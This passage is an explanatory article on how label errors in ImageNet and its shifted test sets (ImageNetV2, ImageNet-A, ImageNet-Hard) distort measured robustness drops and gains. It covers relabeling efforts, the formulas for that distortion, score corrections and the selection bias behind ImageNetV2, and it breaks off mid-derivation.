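# Label errors and distribution-shift benchmarks: how much of the reported robustness gap is real

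## What do robustness benchmarks measure, and how good are their labels?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "pier" or "tabby cat". Its developers train it on labeled examples and then report its accuracy, the share of test images for which its answer matches the label. The test images usually come from the same source as the training images, but the images it is used on often don't. They may come from a different camera, season or hospital, or be drawings instead of photographs. A difference between training data and test data is called a distribution shift, and it usually lowers accuracy. Robustness researchers measure this loss and look for ways to reduce it.

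Much of that research rests on ImageNet, a collection of labeled web photographs released in 2009. The commonly used version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers use the validation images as a test set because the official test set's labels are not public. Errors in those 50,000 labels distort ImageNet scores and also matter for the many test sets that use ImageNet's images, classes or collection method.

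### Drops, gains and gaps

A robustness benchmark needs an original test set, which resembles the training data, and a shifted test set, which differs from it. A model's accuracy drop is its accuracy on the original set minus its accuracy on the shifted set. A robustness gain is the improvement of one model or method over another on the shifted set alone. People easily confuse drops with gains, and the two can point in opposite directions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give a pair of imaginary models:

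| | Original test set | Shifted test set | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

Model B is 1 point more accurate than model A on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops nearly three times as much under the shift. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust, but B is the better choice for someone who only needs to classify the shifted images.

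Both the drop and the gain depend on labels as well as models. Suppose 4 points of B's 14-point drop came from extra wrong labels in the shifted set. If nothing else distorted the other 10 points, they would be B's robustness gap, which is the part of an accuracy drop that is due to the model rather than to labels, sampling or scoring. Papers report the whole drop, but readers tend to take it for the robustness gap.

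That reading assumes that the test labels are correct, and Taori and colleagues state this assumption. They chose natural shifts whose test sets people had reviewed thoroughly, so that only correctly labeled images remained and an ideal classifier would show no substantial drop. The assumption was reasonable in 2020, but later relabeling has made it much harder to defend for ImageNet itself.

### Where shifted images come from

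Builders of shifted test sets have obtained their images in several ways, and the choice affects how labels go wrong.

- Some repeat the original collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, closely followed ImageNet's own procedure to gather the new images of ImageNetV2, and accuracy fell all the same.
- Some corrupt existing images. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation images with added noise, blur, fog or compression, under the old labels, errors included.
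- ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R consist of drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes.
- For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects under controlled conditions, with prescribed poses, viewpoints and backgrounds.
- ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard come from failure screens, rules that keep a test image only if chosen models get it wrong. The makers of ImageNet-A screened web images with ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Those of ImageNet-Hard, as Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, describes, kept images that CLIP misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops. CLIP is a zero-shot image-text model: it learns from images with captions and classifies without training on the test's classes.
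- WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, covers hospitals and places absent from the training data, and groups of people who are scarce in it. Several of its tasks are exercises in domain generalization, which means training on several sources in order to do well on one never seen.

The term "label-noise benchmark" is also ambiguous. It can refer to errors in the test labels, which *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) documented in ten image, text and audio datasets. It can also refer to a test in which experimenters train a model on partly wrong labels and measure how well it learns. Both matter for robustness claims, because wrong test labels distort the measurement, while wrong training labels change the model and may change how it behaves under a shift even when the measurement is sound.

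### How ImageNet got one label per image

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's images were collected and labeled. The 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of meanings. For each class, the researchers sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines, sometimes adding a parent term ("whippet dog") and sometimes translating the query into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch or Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a batch of results with the class definition and a Wikipedia link, and marked the images that contained the object, even in a cluttered scene. An image was included if enough workers marked it. The threshold varied by category, so an image needed more votes to be labeled a Burmese cat than a cat.

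Each ImageNet image got its proposed label from the search query that found it, and workers could only confirm or reject that label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces many of the dataset's systematic errors to this design. The workers did not choose between classes or know what the other classes were, so they could accept "quill" for a picture of a feather boa without knowing that "feather boa" was also a class.

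Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, found 5 errors and reported a precision of 99.7%. The latest relabeling puts the share of wrong labels at about 12%, some 36 times as high. Differences between the images cannot easily explain the gap, because the organizers had split one pool at random into validation and test sets. The gap probably arises because anyone who checks a proposed label in isolation repeats the workers' task and misses the same kinds of errors.

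Labels go wrong in four ways, and the class "tiger cat" illustrates three. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that a good part of the photographs show tigers, which have their own class, so the label is wrong. A few show small wild cats such as ocelots or margays, which none of the 1,000 classes covers, so on a strict reading no label could be right. The striped domestic cats that do belong in the class often count as "tabby cat" too, because the classes overlap. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training images labeled "tiger cat". The model classified 57.2% of them as "tabby", 23.8% as "tiger" and 6.9% as "tiger cat". Some of those classifications are the model's mistakes, but most probably are not.

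Many ImageNet classes besides the cats overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the class ended up full of pictures of sunglasses. The organizers had made sure that no class was an ancestor of another in WordNet, but one image can still fit two classes. For example, an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker". *Bugs in the Data* (2022), which reviewed the 269 wild-animal classes with ecologists, reports that 11.9% of them overlap with other classes and 11.5% lack a clear definition.

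The fourth and most common problem is that one image can have several valid labels. One validation image labeled "picket fence" shows a wedding party in front of the fence, with a gown, a suit and a bow tie, which are all ImageNet classes. A model that answers "gown" is marked wrong even though the image contains one. Tsipras and colleagues had annotators study 10,000 validation images and found 2,156 with objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators picked something other than the labeled object as the main one.

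### Three relabelings

Several groups have re-examined the validation images to correct or complete the labels. Since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they all used models to suggest candidate labels. The groups differ in who judged the candidates and what those people looked for.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) produced the Reassessed Labels (ReaL) in *Are we done with ImageNet?* Five experts labeled 256 images, and the researchers used those labels to narrow 19 models to a group of six whose suggestions still covered at least 97% of the experts' labels. Where all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without showing the image to anyone, which left 24,889 images to judge. Five crowd workers saw each image with up to eight candidate classes at a time and answered yes, no or maybe for each class. A statistical model that estimates each rater's error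 rate turned the answers into labels. For animals, which crowd workers are weak at identifying, the original label counted as a sixth vote. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The remaining 3,163 images, 6.3% of the set, got no label, and ReaL scores exclude them.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs et al., 2020) used fewer and better-trained reviewers, in an experiment that also measured human accuracy. Three of the researchers studied the class distinctions, then spent three months reviewing the top predictions of 72 models on 40,683 images, about half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2. They marked each of 182,597 distinct predictions as correct or incorrect. Of the three efforts, only this one had the same people apply the same rules to both the original and a shifted test set. Like ReaL, it supports multi-label accuracy, the share of images for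 which a model's top prediction is any of the accepted labels.

The Shankar labels could include a class only if some model had predicted it. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 676 answers from a large 2022 model that were mistakes according to these labels. In 298 cases, the answer was right or debatable, or the label was wrong. For 221 of the 676, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had judged whether it was correct. Labels built from old models' predictions therefore tend to understate the accuracy of new ones.

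*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) presented ReImageNet, which relabels all 50,000 validation images from scratch. The team trained seven annotators in-house and gave them related classes in groups, so that a person working on one kind of terrier also saw the others. Before labeling, the annotators looked through the images of each class and used them to write a working definition. They then drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight. An object detector and OpenCLIP supplied optional suggestions. The team had first wanted every visible object labeled, even a distant car wheel a few pixels wide, but dropped this plan because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

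A second pass, with suggestions from newer multimodal language models, was still under way at publication. Results from an earlier round on 625 classes supported doing one. In that round, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, showed annotators images on which GPT-4o's answer differed from their label. The annotators replaced or extended their own label in about half of these cases.

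The counts in ReImageNet divide the validation set as follows:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, and the original is right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One valid label, and the original is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, the original among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several valid labels, the original not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class in the image | 1,886 | 3.8% |

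About 12% of the original labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, including those for the 3.8% of images with no valid class, and 33.3% of images have more than one valid label. Only 57% of the validation set fits the task ImageNet's organizers intended, in which each image has a single, correct label.

### How far to trust corrected labels

The share of images with more than one label depends on the labeling rules as well as the images. Volkov and colleagues put it at 14.9% for ReaL, 18.3% for the Shankar labels (18.2% in the original paper) and 33.3% for ReImageNet. Differences in the labeling instructions account for much of this variation. In ReaL, an image of a computer mouse beside a keyboard keeps one label if all the models predicted "mouse", because no rater saw the image. In the Shankar labels, a background object counts only if it was some model's top prediction. The ReImageNet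 annotators drew boxes around T-shirts and car wheels whether or not any model had predicted them.

The relabelings also disagree about which original labels are wrong. Guo compared ReaL with ReImageNet, excluding the 2% of images whose ReImageNet annotation was unsure. Among the rest, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agree on whether the label is right for 86% of images, but two relabelings that rejected labels at random, at those rates, would agree on about 77%. These figures imply that both reject the label on only about 6% of images, while ReImageNet alone rejects about 5% and ReaL alone about 9%.

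Earlier corrections also disagree with one another. Kisel and colleagues pooled the available ones in 2024 and found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one study, but only 33% of the whole set had identical labels in every study that reviewed them. They attribute the disagreements to different interpretations of the classes. For instance, every validation image labeled "canoe" shows a kayak. An annotator who uses the dictionary definition would reject all 50 labels, while one who infers the class's meaning from its images would accept them.

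So corrected labels can still be wrong. ReImageNet is probably the best available guide for everyday objects, because its annotators studied each class and revisited their decisions. Neither ReImageNet nor ReaL is strong on animals, because both relied on non-expert judgments. If a robustness result holds under one set of corrections but fails under the other, it remains unsettled.

Most shifted test sets have had less scrutiny than ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimated their label errors without relabeling them. They took two strong models that tend to make different mistakes and looked only at images on which both gave the same answer. They then used ReImageNet's labels to measure how often such a shared answer is wrong on ImageNet. On a shifted set, the shared answer contradicts the given label more often than that, and they attribute the excess to bad labels. They estimate that at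 least 4.4% of ImageNetV2, 5.8% of ImageNet-A, 5.6% of ImageNet-Sketch, 2.3% of the ObjectNet images they used and 1.5% of ImageNet-R are mislabeled.

They call these figures lower bounds, assuming that the models behave on shifted images as they do on ImageNet. But robustness benchmarks are meant to test that assumption. If a shift makes two models wrong on the same image more often, which could easily happen with sketches or with images chosen because a classifier failed on them, the method counts the models' failures as label errors. The figures give good reason to suspect the labels of shifted test sets, but they can't be used to determine how much of an accuracy drop is due to those labels.

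## How do wrong test labels change a measured drop or gain?

A wrong label usually makes a correct answer count as a mistake, but occasionally it gives a model credit for the same wrong answer the annotators gave. The effect on a measured drop or gain depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors affect all models alike.

### Random errors

Take a test with K classes and one valid class per image. A model names the valid class for a share *a* of the images, which is its true accuracy. A share *e* of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes, whatever the image shows and whatever the model answers. The model's answer can then match the label in two ways:

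- The model and the label are both right. This happens for a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the images.
- The model and the label are both wrong, and happen to name the same class. Both are wrong for a share (1 − *a*)*e*, and they coincide once in K − 1 such cases.

Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/(K − 1)

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the second term is negligible. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on both the original and the shifted test set, but 5% of the labels are wrong on the original set and 15% on the shifted one. The model scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% on the first and 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% on the second. Its measured accuracy drops by 9 points even though it has no robustness gap.

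The distortion can also run the other way. Give the original set 15% wrong labels and the shifted set 5%, and take a model whose true accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. It scores 76.5% and 76.0%, so a gap of 10 points looks like half a point. In general, with many classes,

measured drop ≈ robustness gap × (1 − *e* on the shifted set) + true original accuracy × (difference between the two error rates)

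where the difference is the shifted set's error rate minus the original's. Each extra percentage point of wrong labels on the shifted set adds about 0.9 points to the drop of a 90% accurate model. Since about 12% of ImageNet's own labels are wrong, a shifted test set with cleaner labels would make models look more robust than they are.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive the same relation for error rates instead of accuracies. They tested it by training a neural network on images of handwritten digits, with 36% of the labels changed at random. After each pass through the training data, they compared the network's accuracy on noisy labels with its accuracy on clean ones, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted straight line.

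Gains behave differently from drops, because both models face the same labels. Rearranging the formula gives

measured accuracy = *a* × (1 − *e*K/(K − 1)) + *e*/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every model, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The measured gain is then the true gain multiplied by 1 − *e*K/(K − 1). If 12% of the labels are wrong, a true gain of 5 points measures as 4.4 points with 1,000 classes and 3.8 points with two. Random errors shrink a gain but leave the better model ahead, unless they are so common that the labels carry no information. They also make a small gain harder to distinguish from chance, because they shrink the gain but hardly reduce the sampling error.

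The measured difference shrinks in this way in any comparison where both sides have the same error rates. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, derives this result for two samples sorted by the same imperfect classifier. If random errors were a paper's only problem, its reported gains would understate the true gains.

Researchers sometimes check a ranking by flipping labels at random and scoring the models again. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models, reports that the order of the models stayed nearly the same across 1,000 such simulations, but adds that this does not rule out systematic bias. Random flips can hardly reverse a ranking except by chance, so this check covers only the least dangerous errors.

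### Errors that favor one model

Real label errors depend on the image. In *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Gala distinguishes errors that are equally likely for every image, errors that are more common in some classes, and errors that are more common for particular images, and considers the last kind the usual one in practice. For example, an image of a tiger is much more likely to be mislabeled "tiger cat" than "laptop".

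When errors have a pattern, the guarantee about rankings no longer holds. Toner and Storkey prove that only evenly spread random errors ensure that the best model on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones, whatever the data and the models. In one of their examples, 42% of the labels had been switched to a particular other class. They fitted decision trees of different depths, and the depth that scored best on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. The ranking can still be right without the guarantee. With neural networks on the same data, the noisy and clean scores peaked at almost the same point in training.

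Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a weaker result for errors that depend only on the class. A perfect model still gets the highest score, 1 − *e*, as long as images of each class carry their correct label more often than any one wrong label. We can infer little from this about how imperfect models rank. The condition may also fail for some ImageNet classes, such as "sunglasses" and "sunglass".

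An exact formula covers every pattern of errors, again for images with one valid class. Among the mislabeled images, let *h* be the share for which the model repeats the wrong label and *w* the share for which it names the valid class. It gets undeserved credit for the first group and loses deserved credit for the second, so

measured accuracy = true accuracy + *e*(*h* − *w*)

With random errors and many classes, *h* is close to zero and *w* equals the model's accuracy elsewhere, which leads back to *a*(1 − *e*). But if one model repeats the annotators' mistakes more often than another, the measured gain can exceed the true one or have the wrong sign. Here is an invented case with 100 images, 10 of them mislabeled:

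| | Model A | Model B | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 90 correctly labeled images | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| Repeats the wrong label | 2 | 5 | |
| Names the valid class of a mislabeled image | 6 | 4 | |
| Score on the original labels | 83 | 86 | +3 |
| True score | 87 | 85 | −2 |

Models can learn to repeat annotators' mistakes because the training labels come from the same procedure as the test labels. A network that has seen many tigers labeled "tiger cat" may answer "tiger cat" for some tigers in the test set. Northcutt and colleagues looked for this in 34 ImageNet models. They took the validation images for which most annotators had preferred another class to the original label, about 3% of the images they scored. On these images, NASNet-large ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The ranking on the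 whole validation set did not change, because these images were too few to outweigh the rest.

The way they found these images probably exaggerates the reversal. They used a ResNet-50's predictions to pick suspicious labels and propose the alternative class, and they counted an image here only if annotators accepted that alternative. This favors ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and perhaps also the smaller ResNet-18. The result is good evidence that models reproduce label errors, but weaker evidence that large models reproduce them much more than small ones do.

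Medical researchers have studied the same problem because they often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a hypothetical example in which the older test misses half of the infected patients and the new one detects 80% of them. The new test's measured detection rate is still 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but rises to 96% if their errors are moderately correlated. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that an imperfect reference can give a classifier no better than a coin toss a high score on one widely used measure.

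In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with those of the reference and the other's did not. Much the same situation arises when robustness researchers compare ImageNet-trained classifiers with zero-shot image-text models, which never trained on ImageNet's labels. The ImageNet-trained model can be marked correct for repeating labeling mistakes in the original test set, then lose that advantage on a shifted set labeled differently. Its measured accuracy drop would then be larger than its true robustness gap, and the zero-shot model would look more robust by comparison.

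Wrong labels can also distort a gain when neither model predicts the wrong labels, if the errors fall mostly on images that one model handles better. Suppose that out of 100 images, model A is right on 80 and model B on 84. B alone is right on 10 images and A alone on 6. Now suppose 6 labels are wrong. If they all fall on images that only B gets right, A scores 80 and B scores 78, so B ranks lower despite being right more often. If they fall on the 6 images that only A gets right, A scores 74 and B scores 84, and the gain of 4 points becomes 10. This could plausibly happen with wildlife images, because a model trained on many nature photographs may identify species more accurately than crowd workers do.

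Choosing test images because a model gets them wrong distorts measured gains even when every label is right. If a benchmark's builders keep only images that model A gets wrong, A scores zero by construction. Another model with the same true accuracy but somewhat different mistakes scores above zero, so it appears more robust than A. This selection also tends to collect mislabeled images, because a model is marked wrong on them as reliably as on hard ones.

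### Images with several valid labels

A label can be right and still count against a correct answer, like "gown" for the wedding picture labeled "picket fence". Suppose that a share *m* of the images has several valid labels, and that a model's multi-label accuracy is *a*. When it names a valid class for an image with several, it picks the designated one (the original label) with probability *r*. It then scores *a* on the single-label images and *ar* on the others:

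measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *m*) + *amr* = *a*(1 − *m* + *mr*)

A model with *a* = 90% and *r* = 70% scores 81.9% if 30% of the images have several valid labels, and 77.9% if 45% do. A shifted test set with more crowded scenes therefore produces a 4-point drop without any robustness gap. A lower *r* also reduces the score. If the people who collected the shifted set tended to label less prominent objects, models would pick the labeled object less often, even with the same number of objects per image.

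*r* can also differ between models, so this mechanism can create a gain, whereas random errors could only shrink one. An ImageNet-trained classifier can learn which of several objects the labels usually name, but a zero-shot model has not been trained on those labels. If both have a multi-label accuracy of 90%, 30% of the images have several valid labels, and *r* is 80% for the first and 65% for the second, they score 84.6% and 80.6%. The 4-point difference reflects knowledge of ImageNet's labeling habits, which does not help identify what is in a picture.

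The formula assumes that a model is equally accurate on crowded and simple images, which may not be true. Small or partly hidden objects are harder to recognize, but an image with five valid labels has five correct answers, so multi-label accuracy can make a model look better than it is on a test set with many labels per image. The score also depends on the relabeling. ReImageNet gives several labels to more than twice as many images as ReaL does, so the same predictions can score differently under each.

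### Lenient and strict scoring

After a relabeling, an evaluator has to decide what to do with the original label when the new annotators rejected it. Lenient scoring keeps it and adds the corrected labels. Strict scoring accepts only the corrected ones. If the corrections are right and complete, strict scoring gives the model's true accuracy. Lenient scoring also credits the model whenever it repeats the old wrong label, so its result is

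lenient accuracy = true accuracy + *eh*

Lenient scoring can raise a score but never lower it, because it still accepts every answer that was accepted before. It corrects answers that were unfairly marked wrong, but not those that were unfairly marked right. In the invented case above, it gives model A 89 and model B 90, so B still leads although A is the better model.

Guo applied both methods to the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. Lenient scoring raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring raised it only from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance. The baselines differ because the strict figures cover only the 87% of images that contain an ImageNet class. On those images, the model gained about 9 points from credit for 26% of its former errors, and lost about 8 points because 13% of its former successes had matched a label for a class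 that was not in the picture. If the label errors had been random, the model would almost never have matched a wrong label out of 1,000 classes, so these matches are also direct evidence that the model and ImageNet's labels share mistakes.

Strict scoring depends more on the relabeling. If the new annotators overlooked an object, a model that names it gets no credit. If they followed the dictionary and rejected "canoe" for a picture of a kayak, a model that learned ImageNet's usage loses a point it arguably deserved. Lenient scoring gives the model credit in the second case. If a relabeling mainly errs by rejecting too many original labels, true accuracy should lie between the strict and lenient results. If it also adds wrong labels, both results can be too high.

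Using models to suggest candidate labels to annotators can reintroduce label errors that models share. An annotator who accepts a wrong suggestion from OpenCLIP creates an error that similar image-text models are likely to repeat. Strict scoring would then count their wrong predictions as correct, just as scoring against the original labels does when ImageNet-trained models repeat ImageNet's mistakes.

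### Correcting a score by known error rates

An evaluator who has relabeled only a sample of a test set can still estimate what a model would have scored on correct labels. Epidemiologists do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines, which carry over to model scores if the labels play the part of the medical test. Their sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that they mark as correct, and their specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that they mark as wrong. Then

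measured accuracy = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

and solving for true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For random errors, the sensitivity is 1 − *e* and the specificity is 1 − *e*/(K − 1), so the denominator is the factor by which such errors shrink a gain. With 1,000 classes, the correction is nearly the same as dividing the measured accuracy by 1 − *e*. In the 90% example, 85.5/0.95 and 76.5/0.85 both equal 90%, so the 9-point drop disappears.

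The division also magnifies uncertainty in the error rates, which are estimated from samples. Guo had one annotator check images from ImageNet-Hard's other sources, and the annotator judged 41% of the labels they could decide on to be wrong. On control images with known answers, the same annotator had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and flagged no correct ones. Dividing 41% by 10/14, the share of wrong labels caught on the controls, gives an estimate of 57%, but the interval runs from 40% to 90% because there were only 14 wrongly labeled controls.

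A measured drop is particularly sensitive to uncertainty about the error rate. If the shifted set's error rate in the 90% example is only known to be between 13% and 17%, the model's true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 88% to 92%. Two models tested on the same set share this uncertainty, so it matters much less for a gain. With random errors, a measured gain of 4 points corresponds to a true gain of 4.6 to 4.8. Estimating an error rate to within 2 points can take many expert checks. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, audited 33,403 wildlife records and needed a median of 603 checks with their own method, which picks the most informative records. A standard method with a comparable statistical guarantee needed 4,154.

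The correction also rests on assumptions that a robustness test can easily violate. The error rates have to come from the same test set, so ImageNet's rate can't simply be applied to ImageNet-Sketch, and they have to hold for the model being tested. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated a related correction for medical tests. It worked well when the new test and the reference made independent errors and failed when their errors were clearly correlated. It could also produce impossible values when a disease was very rare or very common. An impossible value can at least be a sign that an assumption is wrong. If a model scores 87% on a test set with an estimated 15% wrong labels, the correction gives a true accuracy of 102%. Unless chance explains the excess, either the estimated error rate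 is too high or the model is repeating some of the errors.

Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can reverse which model appears better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which language models graded other language models' answers to biology questions. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other. After correction with shared error rates, it appeared 33.0 points less accurate according to one grader and 21.8 points less accurate according to another, and neither confidence interval included zero. Both graders were much worse at judging the better model's answers. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left confidence intervals too wide to be useful. ImageNet's labels are far more reliable than these graders, so errors this large are unlikely there, but a gain of one or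 two points could still appear as a loss.

Fiedler's preferred alternative, PPI++, starts from each model's true accuracy on the checked sample. It then adjusts that accuracy by a fraction of the difference between the model's measured accuracy on the full test set and on the sample. In the biology example, it identified the better model but estimated the gap between the models at about 14 points, so it does not fully correct for very poor grading. PPI++ needs true results for each model separately. It is therefore better suited to image classification, where a relabeled image can be used to score any classifier, than to free-text answers, which people must grade again for every model. With a random relabeled sample, an evaluator does not need to assume that label errors affect all models equally.

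## How much of the ImageNetV2 accuracy drop is real?

ImageNetV2 was designed to avoid any distribution shift from the original ImageNet test set, yet models lost more than 10 points of accuracy on it. Other researchers have since traced parts of that loss to how the images were selected and to images with several valid labels. Their estimates of the remaining loss range from zero to 11 points, mainly because each group matched the two test sets on a different property.

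### How Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set

Researchers had tuned models against the same 50,000 validation images for years, so the models might have become good at those images in particular. New images can reveal this problem, known as adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 of them, ten per class, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

Recht et al. took candidates from Flickr, the source of nearly all the validation images, and searched with the same WordNet synonyms as ImageNet. ImageNet's collection ended in July 2012 and might have used up the best photos from its own period, so they started with photos from the year after that. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on classifiers trained on ImageNet. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers saw each of the 208,145 candidates in a grid of 48 images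 and ticked those that showed the class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it.

ImageNet's organizers had not published the thresholds they used for each class, and workers in 2018 might have judged images differently from workers in 2010 anyway. The team therefore mixed original validation images into the grids to see how often the same workers selected them. For each class, they sorted these selection frequencies into five bins and drew new images in the same proportions. If 40% of a class's validation images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new images came from that range. The frequencies varied widely between classes. Workers selected most "African elephant" images at rates of 0.8 to 1, but often rejected "nail" (the fastener) images because they expected fingernails.

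Finally, the researchers reviewed every image themselves and replaced wrong or duplicate ones, over 33 rounds. The review raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 4 points, so it did not cause the drop. The finished set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images.

Every model scored lower on the new images. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Accuracy drop | Rank on each set |
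|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1st, 3rd |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4th, 1st |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21st, 21st |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43rd, 44th |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64th, 64th |

Recht and colleagues put the drops at 11 to 14 points. Chance cannot explain them, because sampling error is only about 1 point with 10,000 images. The models' ranking hardly changed, and gains carried over in full. PNASNet-large beats AlexNet by 26.4 points on the original images and by 28.2 on the new ones. If adaptive overfitting had produced much of the progress on ImageNet, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the original ones.

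Overfitting that affected all models equally would leave no such trace, but another experiment is evidence against it. The team trained ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 of ImageNet's training images. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if any of the model's five highest-ranked answers matches the label. Accuracy was about 92.6% on each held-out set and 92.5% on the validation images, but 84.7% on ImageNetV2. The validation images are therefore no easier than other ImageNet images, so the ImageNetV2 images must differ in some way.

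### Slightly harder images

Recht and colleagues' own explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. They offer a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, both on the same scale. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier with skill *s* has

accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising μ lowers every classifier's accuracy but leaves the order unchanged. The published scores fit this well. The change in difficulty that takes PNASNet-large from 82.9% to 72.2% would put ResNet-152 at 66.3%, VGG-19 at 61.4% and AlexNet at 42.2%, all within 2 points of their actual scores. The researchers present the model as an illustration rather than the true explanation, but it shows that one uniform increase in difficulty could produce most of the pattern.

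They also built two other test sets from the same Flickr candidates. One took ten images per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other took the ten most frequently selected:

| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
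| Ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule alone changed average accuracy by 14 points, even though the researchers had reviewed the labels in all three sets. If a higher selection frequency indicates an easier image, the images in the middle row (average 0.85) should be easier than the original images (average 0.71), but models did worse on them.

### Why matching on a noisy measurement picks harder images

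*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found an error in the matching that helps explain the puzzle. Ten workers' votes only estimate an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. When builders choose images by this estimate, they choose some of them because of errors in it.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and looks in the fair pile for matches to the rigged coins. About one fair coin in a thousand lands heads all ten times and so counts as a match, and only new flips would show that it lands heads half the time.

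Flickr candidates are like the fair coins, though less extreme. Many search results show the class badly or not at all, so a candidate that eight of ten workers select is often a mediocre image that scored high by chance. ImageNet's organizers had already filtered the validation images, so a validation image with eight votes is more often a good one that scored low by chance. Matching images by vote count therefore pairs worse new images with better old ones. Tsipras and colleagues mention that a low score in the new vote for an image already in ImageNet is probably an underestimate. The averages of 0.73 and 0.71 could not reveal the mismatch, because the 0.73 was calculated from the same votes used to select the new images.

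A simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the candidates' true selection frequency *s* follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, which for α = β = 2 is a symmetric hump around 0.5. Suppose also that the organizers kept each original image with a probability proportional to its true frequency. The original images' frequencies then follow Beta(α + 1, β), which is the candidates' curve multiplied by *s* and rescaled.

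Now *n* workers vote on each candidate, and the builders keep those with *k* votes at a rate that reproduces the original images' vote counts. In this model, that rate is proportional to α + *k*. A candidate with true frequency *s* gets *ns* votes on average, so its chance of being kept is proportional to α + *ns*. A perfect match would require a chance proportional to *s* alone. The extra α is the same for good and bad images, so it lets in an unfiltered sample of the pool. The result is

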